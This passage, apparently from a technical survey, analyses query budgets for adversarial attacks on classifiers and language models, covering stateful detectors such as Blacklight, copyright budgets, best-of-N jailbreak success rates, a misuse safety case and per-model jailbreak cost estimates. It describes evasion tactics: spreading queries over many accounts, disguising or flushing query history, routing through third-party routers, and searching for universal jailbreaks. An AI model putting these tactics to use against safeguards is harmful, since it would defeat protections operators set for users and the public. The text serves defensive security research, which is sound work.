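Failures are also harder to count for a classifier. A module can detect a wrong password and a QUIC endpoint can detect a wrong tag, but a classifier cannot distinguish a successful attack from a correct answer. Abstentions are the closest thing to a visible failure, but ordinary images cause them too. At the 12% rate that Cohen and colleagues measured for PREDICT with 100 noisy copies, an honest user would reach 100 abstentions after about 830 photographs.

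Counting only consecutive abstentions would keep that user under the limit, but an attacker could also stay under it by submitting an easy photograph after every 99 abstentions. Someone guessing passwords cannot reset the count without knowing the password or waiting for the user to log in. An operator who uses abstentions as a signal should therefore keep a running total, as QUIC does, and compare it with the number an honest user would produce.

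Modules and classifiers also differ in how they can recover once the budget runs out. A module can require a new random password, which makes the attacker's earlier failures useless. Retraining a classifier takes far longer and achieves less, since altered images that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. After retraining, an operator should therefore not restart the count of attempts the certificate does not cover without evidence that the old attacks fail on the new model.

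## Counting one attacker's queries across many accounts

A password limit counts the guesses made against one account, whoever makes them. A classifier has no such target to count against, so operators usually limit how many queries each customer's account can send. An attacker can open several accounts, which gives a total of

Q = rate per account × number of accounts × time.

The operator sets the rate, and the period comes from the security claim. The attacker chooses the number of accounts, which the operator may never learn.

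Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day for thirty days. The operator assumes that an attacker has one account and chooses α to keep the chance of any false certificate below 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the attacker has more accounts. The radii are for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes. The last column assumes that each uncovered attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success.

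| Accounts | Q | Bound on false certificates at α = 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | α needed for a 0.1% bound | Largest radius at that α | Chance of an uncovered success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.79 | 3% |
| 10 | 300,000 | 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.77 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 30,000,000 | 100% | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.75 | almost 100% |

If the operator underestimates the number of accounts by a factor of a thousand, the bound on false certificates becomes useless. But planning for 1,000 accounts from the start would reduce the largest radius only from 1.79 to 1.75. Uncovered attempts can't be remedied with such a small loss, so they are the main reason to find out how many accounts one attacker controls.

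*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) defines an attacker's query budget as the total number of calls to a service. Money, quotas, rate limits and monitoring restrict this number, which also depends on how well the attacker can get round those measures. The paper cites OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, hid the origin of its queries by sending them through third-party routers.

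A price per query limits the total more directly. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) quotes $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image-recognition service. At that price, 30 million queries cost $45,000, whether they come from one account or a thousand. The operator then has to estimate how much the attacker can spend instead of how many accounts the attacker has. Free trial queries for new customers would weaken this limit, because the attacker could get more of them by opening more accounts.

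### Remembering each account's queries

An operator can also try to limit only the queries that look like part of an attack. The black-box attacks described earlier send long runs of very similar images, which ordinary customers rarely send. Chen and colleagues' detector looks for these runs.

1. A small neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
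2. The system stores the lists for each account's recent queries.
3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar stored queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the system bans the account and clears its history.

An attacker loses an account with each detection, so Chen and colleagues count detections to measure how many accounts an attack needs. They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 0.05. The last column below shows the number of queries per detection.

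| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts needed | Queries per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates the model's gradient | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary attack, which follows the decision boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES with images disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Attack through a locally trained copy of the model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

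The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught the two unmodified attacks almost as soon as it could. In effect, it allows an account about 51 similar queries. Disguising the images raised this limit to 138, so that attack needed 97 accounts.

An attacker with a single account could wait for the stored queries to expire. If the system keeps them for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections this way takes more than a year. If it keeps only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could instead push out the old ones by submitting unrelated images. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial image, compared with $20 without the detector. Both calculations favor the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows which query would trigger the alarm.

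Opening 97 accounts avoids the wait and the extra queries. It is also cheaper than $1,500 unless accounts cost more than about $15 each. The detector's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts, for example whether each one requires a valid phone number or credit card.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived as queries in random order. At that rate, a million honest queries would cause about 1,000 false alarms, each of which could get an honest customer banned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

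The detector also misses attacks that don't involve a run of similar queries. An attacker can prepare an image on another model and submit only the finished version. Someone who wants any wrong label can send unrelated photographs. The classifier in these tests was 92% accurate, so about 13 photographs should be enough.

### Comparing queries across all accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier ones from every account. The system coarsely rounds an image's pixel values, then computes a small set of hashes from different parts of the image to serve as its fingerprint. A small change to the image leaves most of these hashes the same. If a new fingerprint shares enough hashes with any stored one, the system flags the query and can refuse to answer it.

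Blacklight detected most of the attacks after two to six queries and the boundary attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the boundary attack. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% because it clears the history after each detection and needs about 51 more queries before it can flag another.

Li and colleagues tested attackers who kept querying after a detection. The attacks never succeeded when Blacklight refused every flagged query, but they succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the per-account detector.

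If the fingerprints work as intended, extra accounts no longer help, and the attacker has to wait for the system to clear its stored fingerprints. Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two. An attacker who could send five similar queries a day undetected would need about five and a half years to send 10,000.

Comparing queries across all accounts makes false alarms harder to avoid. If two unrelated honest images match with probability p, a new image compared with N stored ones causes a false alarm with probability at most Np. To keep this bound at or below 0.1%, p can be at most one in a million when comparing against one account's 1,000 stored queries, but at most one in a billion when comparing against a million queries stored across the service.

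Honest customers also send similar images, such as copies of the same news photograph. The system can safely answer exact copies by repeating its stored first answer, as described earlier, but a cropped copy may still trigger the alarm.

### Catching more attacks and flagging more honest users

Both detectors need a similarity threshold. A looser threshold catches attack queries that are farther apart but also flags more honest images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well such a detector can do. The proof assumes an attacker who adds random noise with standard deviation β to each colour value, and a detector that flags two images if their features (the numbers it compares) are within a distance τ.

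1. Suppose the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images themselves.
2. Let f be the chance that the detector flags a pair of honest images, and M the average distance between such images. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, then shows that τ can be at most K_U M/(1 − f).
3. The detector can flag an attack query only if the length of the added noise, measured as an ℓ₂ norm, is at most τ/K_L.
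4. Together, these give

detection rate ≤ P(length of the noise ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − f)).

A lower false-alarm rate f or wider noise lowers this ceiling, but the ceiling falls below one half only if the noise is typically longer than the average distance between two honest images. With β = 0.01, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.55, while two images that differ by 0.1 in every colour value are 5.5 apart. For noise this small, the theorem does not rule out almost perfect detection.

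A simpler theorem in the same work covers a detector that rounds each colour value. Its formula mistakenly uses the chance that *every* value rounds differently after the noise, where the proof needs the chance that *at least one* does. The printed bound is still true, but for real images it is usually too close to 100% to be useful.

Experiments give stronger evidence of a practical trade-off. Hooda and colleagues tested two fingerprint-based detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, on collections of a million images, though in one setting they extrapolated from 100,000. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more legitimate ones, and wider noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors performed poorly once β exceeded 0.01.

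Spreading the queries out also has drawbacks for the attacker. When Chen and colleagues made one disguise stronger, the attack needed 24,500 queries instead of 13,500, and its success rate fell from 55% to 43%. More queries also give the defender more chances to detect the attack. A detector with only a 10% independent chance of catching each query has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one in 50. But false alarms accumulate in the same way, so an honest customer who sends many queries is also likely to be flagged eventually.

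Later results have mostly favoured attackers. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that an adaptive attack published in 2023 can evade similarity-based detectors, and that catching it requires loosening the detection threshold, which causes many more false alarms. They also evaded Blacklight with a modified boundary attack.

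Their own detector checks whether the classifier's confidence scores show a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier outputs, whereas frames from a security camera may look alike but don't depend on the classifier's output for the previous frame. This check helped reduce the false-positive rate to 0.06, compared with 0.42 for other recent detectors, while the detection rate reached 1.00. A false-positive rate of 0.06 would still mean 60 false alarms per 1,000 benign sequences, which is too many for automatic bans.

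*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests of ten policies for language-model services that cannot tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. On kinds of task new to the defences, every policy that kept false refusals within fixed limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all by the second.

### An allowance measured in nats

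A similarity detector estimates when someone has asked too many related questions. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) instead derives a limit from a proof. A language model may reproduce copyrighted text from its training data. To reduce this risk, a service can use an anchor, a model trained without the protected work. The anchor writes n complete answers to each prompt, and the service returns one of them.

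The service can return a particular text only if at least one of the n drafts contains it. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most n times the anchor's chance of producing that text in a single draft. This holds however the service chooses among the drafts, even if it searches them for the protected text.

The budget uses nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. Multiplying a probability by e, about 2.72, adds one nat. With n = 8, a response can multiply a text's probability by at most 8, so it counts as ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, against the budget. Nats also measure how unlikely the anchor is to write a text. The protected passages that Vijayavallabh tried to extract had a median length of about 260 tokens (words or parts of words) and a median of 849 nats, which means the anchor would write a passage at that median with probability e⁻⁸⁴⁹.

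The budget adds up because probabilities multiply across responses. The anchor writes new drafts for each prompt, so each response can multiply the probability by at most n. After m responses, the total factor is at most nᵐ, or m ln n nats. This bound holds even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers, just as an attacker may choose each image after seeing earlier results when the noise is fresh.

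When n = 8, a cap of 400 nats per user allows 400/2.08, or 192, responses. If the anchor would produce a particular set of answers containing the passage with probability e⁻⁸⁴⁹, the user's chance of getting those answers is still at most about 10⁻¹⁹⁵. Once the budget reaches the passage's 849 nats, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits that chance.

Counting the average increase in log-probability instead of the largest possible one can raise the allowance to 332 responses. Each response then uses only 1.204 nats, provided the service always returns the highest-scoring draft and no scores tie. But the guarantee is far weaker, because the average can stay low even if a very large increase occasionally occurs. An average budget of 400 nats allows the median passage to appear with a probability of up to about 47%.

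The same cap allows very few responses from a different method, which counts every token against the budget as it steers the anchor towards a stronger model that may have seen the protected work. At the setting the method's designers used, Vijayavallabh certifies a 200-token response at 600 nats, which exceeds the cap. Counting the measured average of 165 nats instead would allow two responses.

Shorter protected texts leave much smaller allowances.

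| Protected text | Median cost in nats | Responses at n = 8 | Responses at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| 50 tokens | 160 | 76 | 38 |
| About 260 tokens | 849 | 408 | 204 |

These limits apply to the combined total for everyone who might pool their answers. Two users who each receive 192 responses have together used 798 nats, still less than the longest passage's 849. A third such user would raise the total to about 1,198 and leave the passage without a guarantee. To keep the guarantee, all users together can receive at most 408 responses. For a 50-token excerpt at n = 64, the combined limit would be 38, a cap that Vijayavallabh says "few public services would accept".

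The small query allowances are for text that users collect in pieces. If the whole excerpt has to appear in one response, the chances from each query add instead of multiplying, so the bound for a 50-token excerpt is still below 10⁻⁶⁰ after 10,000 queries at n = 64. Users can collect the text in pieces only if the selection rule steers towards it. A rule that has never seen the work and takes no instructions from the user cannot do this, so in practice a service with such a rule can drop the cap, but the certificate cannot establish that the rule meets those conditions.

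Vijayavallabh also tested a rule designed to help the attacker extract the text one token at a time. After 50 queries at n = 64, the attacker had recovered none of 100 excerpts, although the certificate no longer covered 88 of them. The bound is therefore loose, at least against this attack, but another attack might do better.

### Whose budget a query uses

An operator can keep a separate budget for each account, a separate budget for each protected item, or a single budget for the whole service. A protected item might be a copyrighted work or a group of similar images.

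| Budget | How an attacker gets more queries | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Per account | Opens more accounts | A heavy user can run out, but others are unaffected |
| Per protected item | Disguises queries so that the system doesn't connect them with the item | Others can use up the allowance for the same item |
| Whole service | Waits for the next period | Anyone can use up the allowance for everyone |

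Sun and colleagues compared separate and shared records in a test unusually favourable to the defender, who knew exactly what each request could contribute to a harmful task but not who would combine the answers. With a separate record for each account, attackers using new accounts always succeeded, but the service refused no honest requests. A single record for all users stopped every attack, but the service also refused 22% of honest requests for the same capabilities.

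A budget for the whole service avoids this problem because it treats every query as if it came from the same attacker. But an attacker can use up the budget on purpose, much as someone can lock a user out by entering wrong passwords. Suppose a service accepts a million queries a month and limits each account to 1,000 a day. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can exhaust the month's budget on the first day. The security claim remains true, but honest customers have no service until the next month.

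The operator can reduce this risk by dividing the budget. Out of the million queries, it might reserve 600,000 for customers whose identity it has checked, with a monthly limit of 1,000 each, and leave 400,000 for everyone else. An attacker with newly opened accounts could then exhaust only the 400,000. Using up the reserve would take 600 verified accounts. The overall Q is still a million, so the claim doesn't depend on reliable identity checks, which affect only who gets served during an attack.

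The service doesn't need a query limit to control false certificates if it uses the earlier schedule α = δ/(t(t + 1)). With δ = 10⁻³ and σ = 0.5, even the ten-millionth query could certify a radius of 1.68 from 100,000 unanimous votes. The schedule doesn't address uncovered attempts, so the operator still needs a query limit for those.

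## Repeated prompts and a written safety case for a language model

Developers train chat assistants to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Certified radii are of little use against jailbreaks, because an attacker can reword a request in countless ways and no simple distance between texts shows which versions have the same meaning. Certificates therefore cover almost no attempts against a language model, and most of the evidence comes from trying attacks and counting how many succeed. Testers who try each request only once will underestimate an attacker who can try a thousand times.

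### Success after N attempts

Suppose testers have a list of harmful requests and run a randomized attack N times on each. The success rate after N attempts is the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. If every request had the same chance θ of success per attempt, this share would be 1 − (1 − θ)^N, as for an image submitted N times. At θ = 5%, 100 attempts per request would succeed on 99.4% of requests.

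In practice some requests are much harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, its mean is a/(a + b) and its density is θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1)/B(a, b), where the beta function B(a, b) makes the total area equal to 1. The success curve follows in four steps.

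1. A request with success chance θ withstands all N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N.
2. Multiplying this by the density gives θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b+N−1)/B(a, b).
3. The numerator has the same form as before, with b + N in place of b, so its area is B(a, b + N). The share of requests that withstand every attempt is therefore B(a, b + N)/B(a, b).
4. Success after N attempts is 1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b).

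With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the mean is again 5%, but the curve is very different.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 5% | Rates vary, mean 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 31% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 97% |

In this example, about a third of requests have a success chance below 1%, and about a sixth have a chance above 10%. The attacker breaks the easy requests early and needs far more attempts for the hard ones. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), so at a = 0.5 the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve it.

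The lower curve is reassuring only if the attacker wants the answer to one particular request. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with the mean probability, here 5%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is again 99.4%. Anyone claiming that a service will give no harmful answers has to use this higher figure, or a still higher one if the attacker can tell which requests are easy.

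### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues tested whether 100 attempts per request are enough to predict the result of 1,000. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with three automated attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges, which are models that decide whether an answer is harmful. For each of the twelve combinations, they collected 10,000 attempts per request, enough to establish the true success rate after 1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random for each request, fitted a and b, and predicted that rate.

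Their best method starts from the measured success S after n attempts and uses only a from the fit:

predicted success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^a.

In the example above, 29.1% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Ten times as many attempts should reduce that to 29.1% × 10^(−0.5), or 9.2%, close to the exact 9.6%.

Over the twelve combinations, the predictions missed the true value by an average of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.) A simpler method, which uses each request's measured success rate as θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^N, missed by 12.04 points. It does worse because it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

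Most of the remaining errors make the model look safer than it is. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, the worst by about six points (82.5% against a true 88.6%). The Beta distribution fitted only nine of the twelve combinations well; one fit was borderline and two failed. A developer who uses the method should add a margin to its predictions.

Extrapolating much further would be risky. The experiment covered a tenfold increase, whereas a budget of a million attempts is a thousand times larger than any it tested. With that many attempts, the result depends on the hardest requests. Under a Beta distribution every request eventually succeeds, but if some never do, the curve levels off below 100%. A hundred attempts can't distinguish these cases, because a request with a one in 10,000 chance of success will almost always fail all hundred times.

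A single-attempt score can also rank attacks in the wrong order, leading a developer to work on the one that succeeds less often over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted curves imply a first-attempt success rate of about 27% for one attack and 15% for another. By 15 attempts the second was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

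In Feng and colleagues' simulations, testers with a limited number of attempts did better by trying many requests about ten times each than by trying a few requests hundreds of times. Feng and colleagues tested no frontier models, so their percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. They also assumed that attempts on a request are independent, so the curve doesn't account for attackers who learn from refusals or services that ban accounts.

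Mistakes by the judge compound too. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, then with 100 attempts at each request it will flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

### Counting only attacks that succeed every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a measure that filters out such accidents. They count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k evaluations find a harmful answer. They used two judges to test four published attacks on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

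This drop came from the judges. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts repeatable, the success rate was the same after ten evaluations as after one. The experiment shows that random verdicts can inflate a published success rate, but it is weak evidence that the jailbreaks themselves are unreliable. The paper describes its test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

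The two ways of counting diverge quickly as attempts increase. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. Under the Beta distribution above, 31% of requests succeed at least once in ten attempts, but only about 0.0002% would succeed all ten times.

| Security claim | Measure to use |
|---|---|
| An attacker with N attempts does not get a particular harmful answer | At least one success in N attempts on that request |
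| An attacker does not get any harmful answer from the service | At least one success over the whole budget |
| Nobody has a jailbreak reliable enough to share or sell | Success on every one of k attempts |

A low score on the every-time measure offers no protection when a single answer can cause the harm. The measure is more relevant when a harmful project needs many answers in a row, or when one person finds a jailbreak and others use it.

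Setting the assistant's temperature to zero does not guarantee the same answer each time an attacker repeats a prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Storing the first answer and reusing it would be more dependable, although an attacker can avoid the stored answer by changing a word in the prompt.

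### Certificates for single prompts

Some defences do come with a certificate. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the method and proves its certificate, which covers attacks that add a block of text to a request. The proof assumes that the added text stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to survive such changes with probability at most ε.

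The defence fails on a prompt if more than half of the altered copies get a harmful answer, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. Let s be the chance that one altered copy still gets a harmful answer. Then s is at most ε plus the chance that fewer than k characters of the added text change. If s is 10%, the results are as follows.

| Copies per prompt | Failure probability for one prompt | Union bound for 1,000 prompts | Union bound for a million prompts |
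|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% | above 100% |
| 20 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.07% | 71% |
| 40 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000002% | 0.002% |

As with images, a few extra votes allow a much larger query budget, as long as the system draws new random changes for every prompt. But each extra vote requires another answer from the language model.

The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes a value of s for every attack text the attacker might choose, whereas CERTIFY measures the vote share for the input it receives. Testers can estimate s only for attacks they already have. If an attacker finds a text with s above one half, adding copies makes the harmful answer more likely to win the vote. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that a certificate of this kind doesn't cover attacks that don't meet its condition, and that against those attacks the system is only as safe as the undefended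 model. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also seeks a guarantee for smoothed prompts.

### A safety case based on the time attackers need

A developer without a certificate can still use measurements to argue that its system is safe. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write such an argument for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could give someone real help in causing large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The top claim in this one is that the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm.

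The threat comes from novices, people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The case counts their projects, which are efforts of more than two weeks to cause the harm and may each involve many queries. Because the threshold limits *expected* harm, the risks of separate projects add up, much as expected false certificates add up to Qα.

The main evidence comes from a red team, people whom the developer pays to get past its safeguards.

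1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get these requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).
3. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
4. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost, then combines and extends the curves.

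Letting the team start with the easiest requests makes the estimate conservative, because a real project needs particular answers. The developer also pays large bonuses for success, excludes anyone who owns shares in the company, and gives the team whatever resources a novice could obtain.

Account bans need a separate test because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, members see a notice when they would have been banned, but they can continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a member fulfils ten requests in 20 hours and would have lost four accounts, each taking 15 hours to replace, the curve shows ten requests at 80 hours, which is the original 20 plus 60 for replacing accounts.

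This safety case has no separate axis for the number of queries, so it relies on bans to account for them. A script can send 1,000 versions of a prompt overnight, unattended. If the filters flag every version and the service bans an account after ten flags, the attacker needs 100 accounts, which take 1,500 hours at the same replacement time. If the filters flag only one version in ten, the time falls to 150 hours. If they flag none, the script takes almost none of the attacker's time, so the accuracy of the evasion curve depends on how well the red team uses automation.

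Patching also limits how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. The hypothetical developer retrains its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-team member with a working jailbreak could get every request on the list fulfilled before the next patch, but experts judge that a novice would gain nothing further from answers beyond the first three each day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

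### From time to risk

The evasion curve gives a number of hours, which says nothing about harm until the developer knows how long people are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that exists without it:

risk = projects per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average is over the different lengths of time that novices are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the chance by slowing a project down. If a novice would need 30 days to get r answers from an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for those answers takes another 30 days, the same progress takes 60 days. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

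The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. They assume 100 projects a year, safeguards that double the time needed, and a 0.3% chance of success after 45 days with the unprotected assistant. A user of the safeguarded assistant therefore has a 0.3% chance of success after 90 days.

| Time invested | Share of projects | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
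|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 180 days | 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.125 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.42 expected successes a year, and the safeguarded one adds 0.075. If 10% of novices persisted for 180 days instead of 5%, and the share stopping at 30 days fell by the same amount, the safeguarded figure would rise by a third to 0.10. The share of novices who persist for 180 days comes from asking experts, and no red-team exercise can measure it.

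Two details of the formulas need correcting before use. The printed equation for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This is evidently a misprint, since it would make the uplift of any safeguarded assistant zero or negative. The time adjustment can also reduce the estimated chance of success too much. If safeguards made a project ten times slower, the formula would give a novice who invests 180 days almost no chance of success, although in this example the same person would have a 0.5% chance without using the assistant. The developer should use the higher of the adjusted curve and the no-assistant curve at each point, or the excess reduction will hide real uplift elsewhere.

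The model also treats projects as independent, but one person can publish a jailbreak that works for everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case by having all safeguards suddenly stop working. Because projects take months, the risk in their example takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin. The three-month figure depends on the example's settings, and the argument fails for any harm that needs only a few answers or a few days.

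Much of the case rests on judgement, as its main steps show.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Only one pathway could push risk over the threshold | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| Red-team members are better at evasion than novices | Hiring and pay, plus judgement |
| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | Argument from what models could do in 2025 |
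| Bans cost at least the estimated time | Measurement, adjusted by experts for illegal methods the team can't try |
| The uplift model does not understate risk | Expert estimates of its inputs and assumptions |
| The developer reacts within a month and keeps safeguards in place | Written policy |

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters but argue that it is better than no model. That seems right for finding which assumptions matter most, but it does not justify quoting the model's result to two significant figures. The argument about behaviour in tests also needs new evidence for every new generation of models.

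### The price of a jailbreak

A budget can also be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay in model fees to find one universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on at least 75% of the test requests in one area of harm. The attacker pays this once and can then reuse the jailbreak, so the estimate is not a price per harmful answer.

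The calculation assumes an attacker who works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests each remaining candidate on about 100 more requests. The expected cost is the price per query, times the queries spent per candidate, times the number of candidates needed, with a correction for near-duplicates. These estimates come from tests of 1,000 random candidates in June and July 2026.

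| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

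"Over $14,200" means that the search found no universal jailbreak. When none of n random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in every n candidates in the pool would. This sets a minimum expected cost for finding a universal jailbreak, if the pool contains one. The figure applies only to random search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they acknowledge can be especially effective against the most robust models. Skill also matters, since an experienced red-teamer's 500 hand-picked candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 among the 1,000 random ones.

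The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's procedure. Without the eight-request screening, the estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rise roughly five- to elevenfold. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the leaderboard is better evidence of the relative strength of the safeguards than of the cost of a jailbreak. The estimates also exclude labour and replacement accounts, and they are for an attacker who already has the testing software. Taken at face value, $14,200 is within the $30,000 that a novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case might have.

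Errors by the automated judges matter less here than in a count of single successes. Compared with human labels, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, far too few for a useless candidate to pass the 75% mark. They also missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the count probably omits some universal jailbreaks.

The earlier success curve gives another way to estimate the cost per answer. At an assumed price of one cent per query, and with the Beta distribution used above, an attacker willing to spend 28 cents on each request would succeed on half of them. Reaching 90% would take about $9 per request, and 99% about $925. The average cost of a success is useless as a summary here, because the average number of attempts needed is infinite when *a* is 1 or less, and *a* was below 1 in ten of Feng and colleagues' twelve fits. A cost-based claim should therefore state what share of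 requests an attacker can get answered for a given sum per request.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also monitors the prices of jailbreaks that other people sell. If one goes on sale for less than a novice might pay, the developer buys it and trains the safeguards against it. A market price reflects the work of many attackers, including those who adapt, but the developer sees it only when someone offers a jailbreak for sale.

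## An upload filter and its claim for a year of service

A safety case for images can rely more on proof than the language-model safety case, which rests mostly on judgement because certificates cover so few of the ways to reword a request. Suppose a service checks every upload against a list of known pictures it must not publish, such as illegal images or copyrighted photographs. It receives 10 million uploads a day, or 3.65 billion a year, and its operator wants to keep the chance of any false certificate during the year below δ = 1%. These figures are illustrative, but the measurements below come from *Double Down on Defense*, which tests a smoothed matching system called DualShield.

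### What a perceptual hash is and what DualShield certifies

A perceptual hash turns an image into a compact code, here a string of bits, so that similar pictures get similar codes. The filter stores the hash of each listed picture, called a reference, and reports a match when an upload's hash is close enough to a stored one. In the DualShield tests, two hashes matched if no more than 20% of their bits differed.

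This tolerance lets the filter recognise a resized or recompressed copy, but an attacker can evade the filter by altering a copy until it falls outside the tolerance. In *Double Down on Defense*, attackers with full knowledge of the hash got altered copies past six of eight unprotected hashes every time, and past the other two about 94% of the time.

DualShield treats the matching rule as a base classifier with two classes, match and non-match. It then runs CERTIFY on the reference and the upload at α = 0.001. For each vote, it adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 to both images, hashes the noisy images and compares the hashes. It takes 100 votes to choose the candidate and 5,000 new ones to compute the radius.

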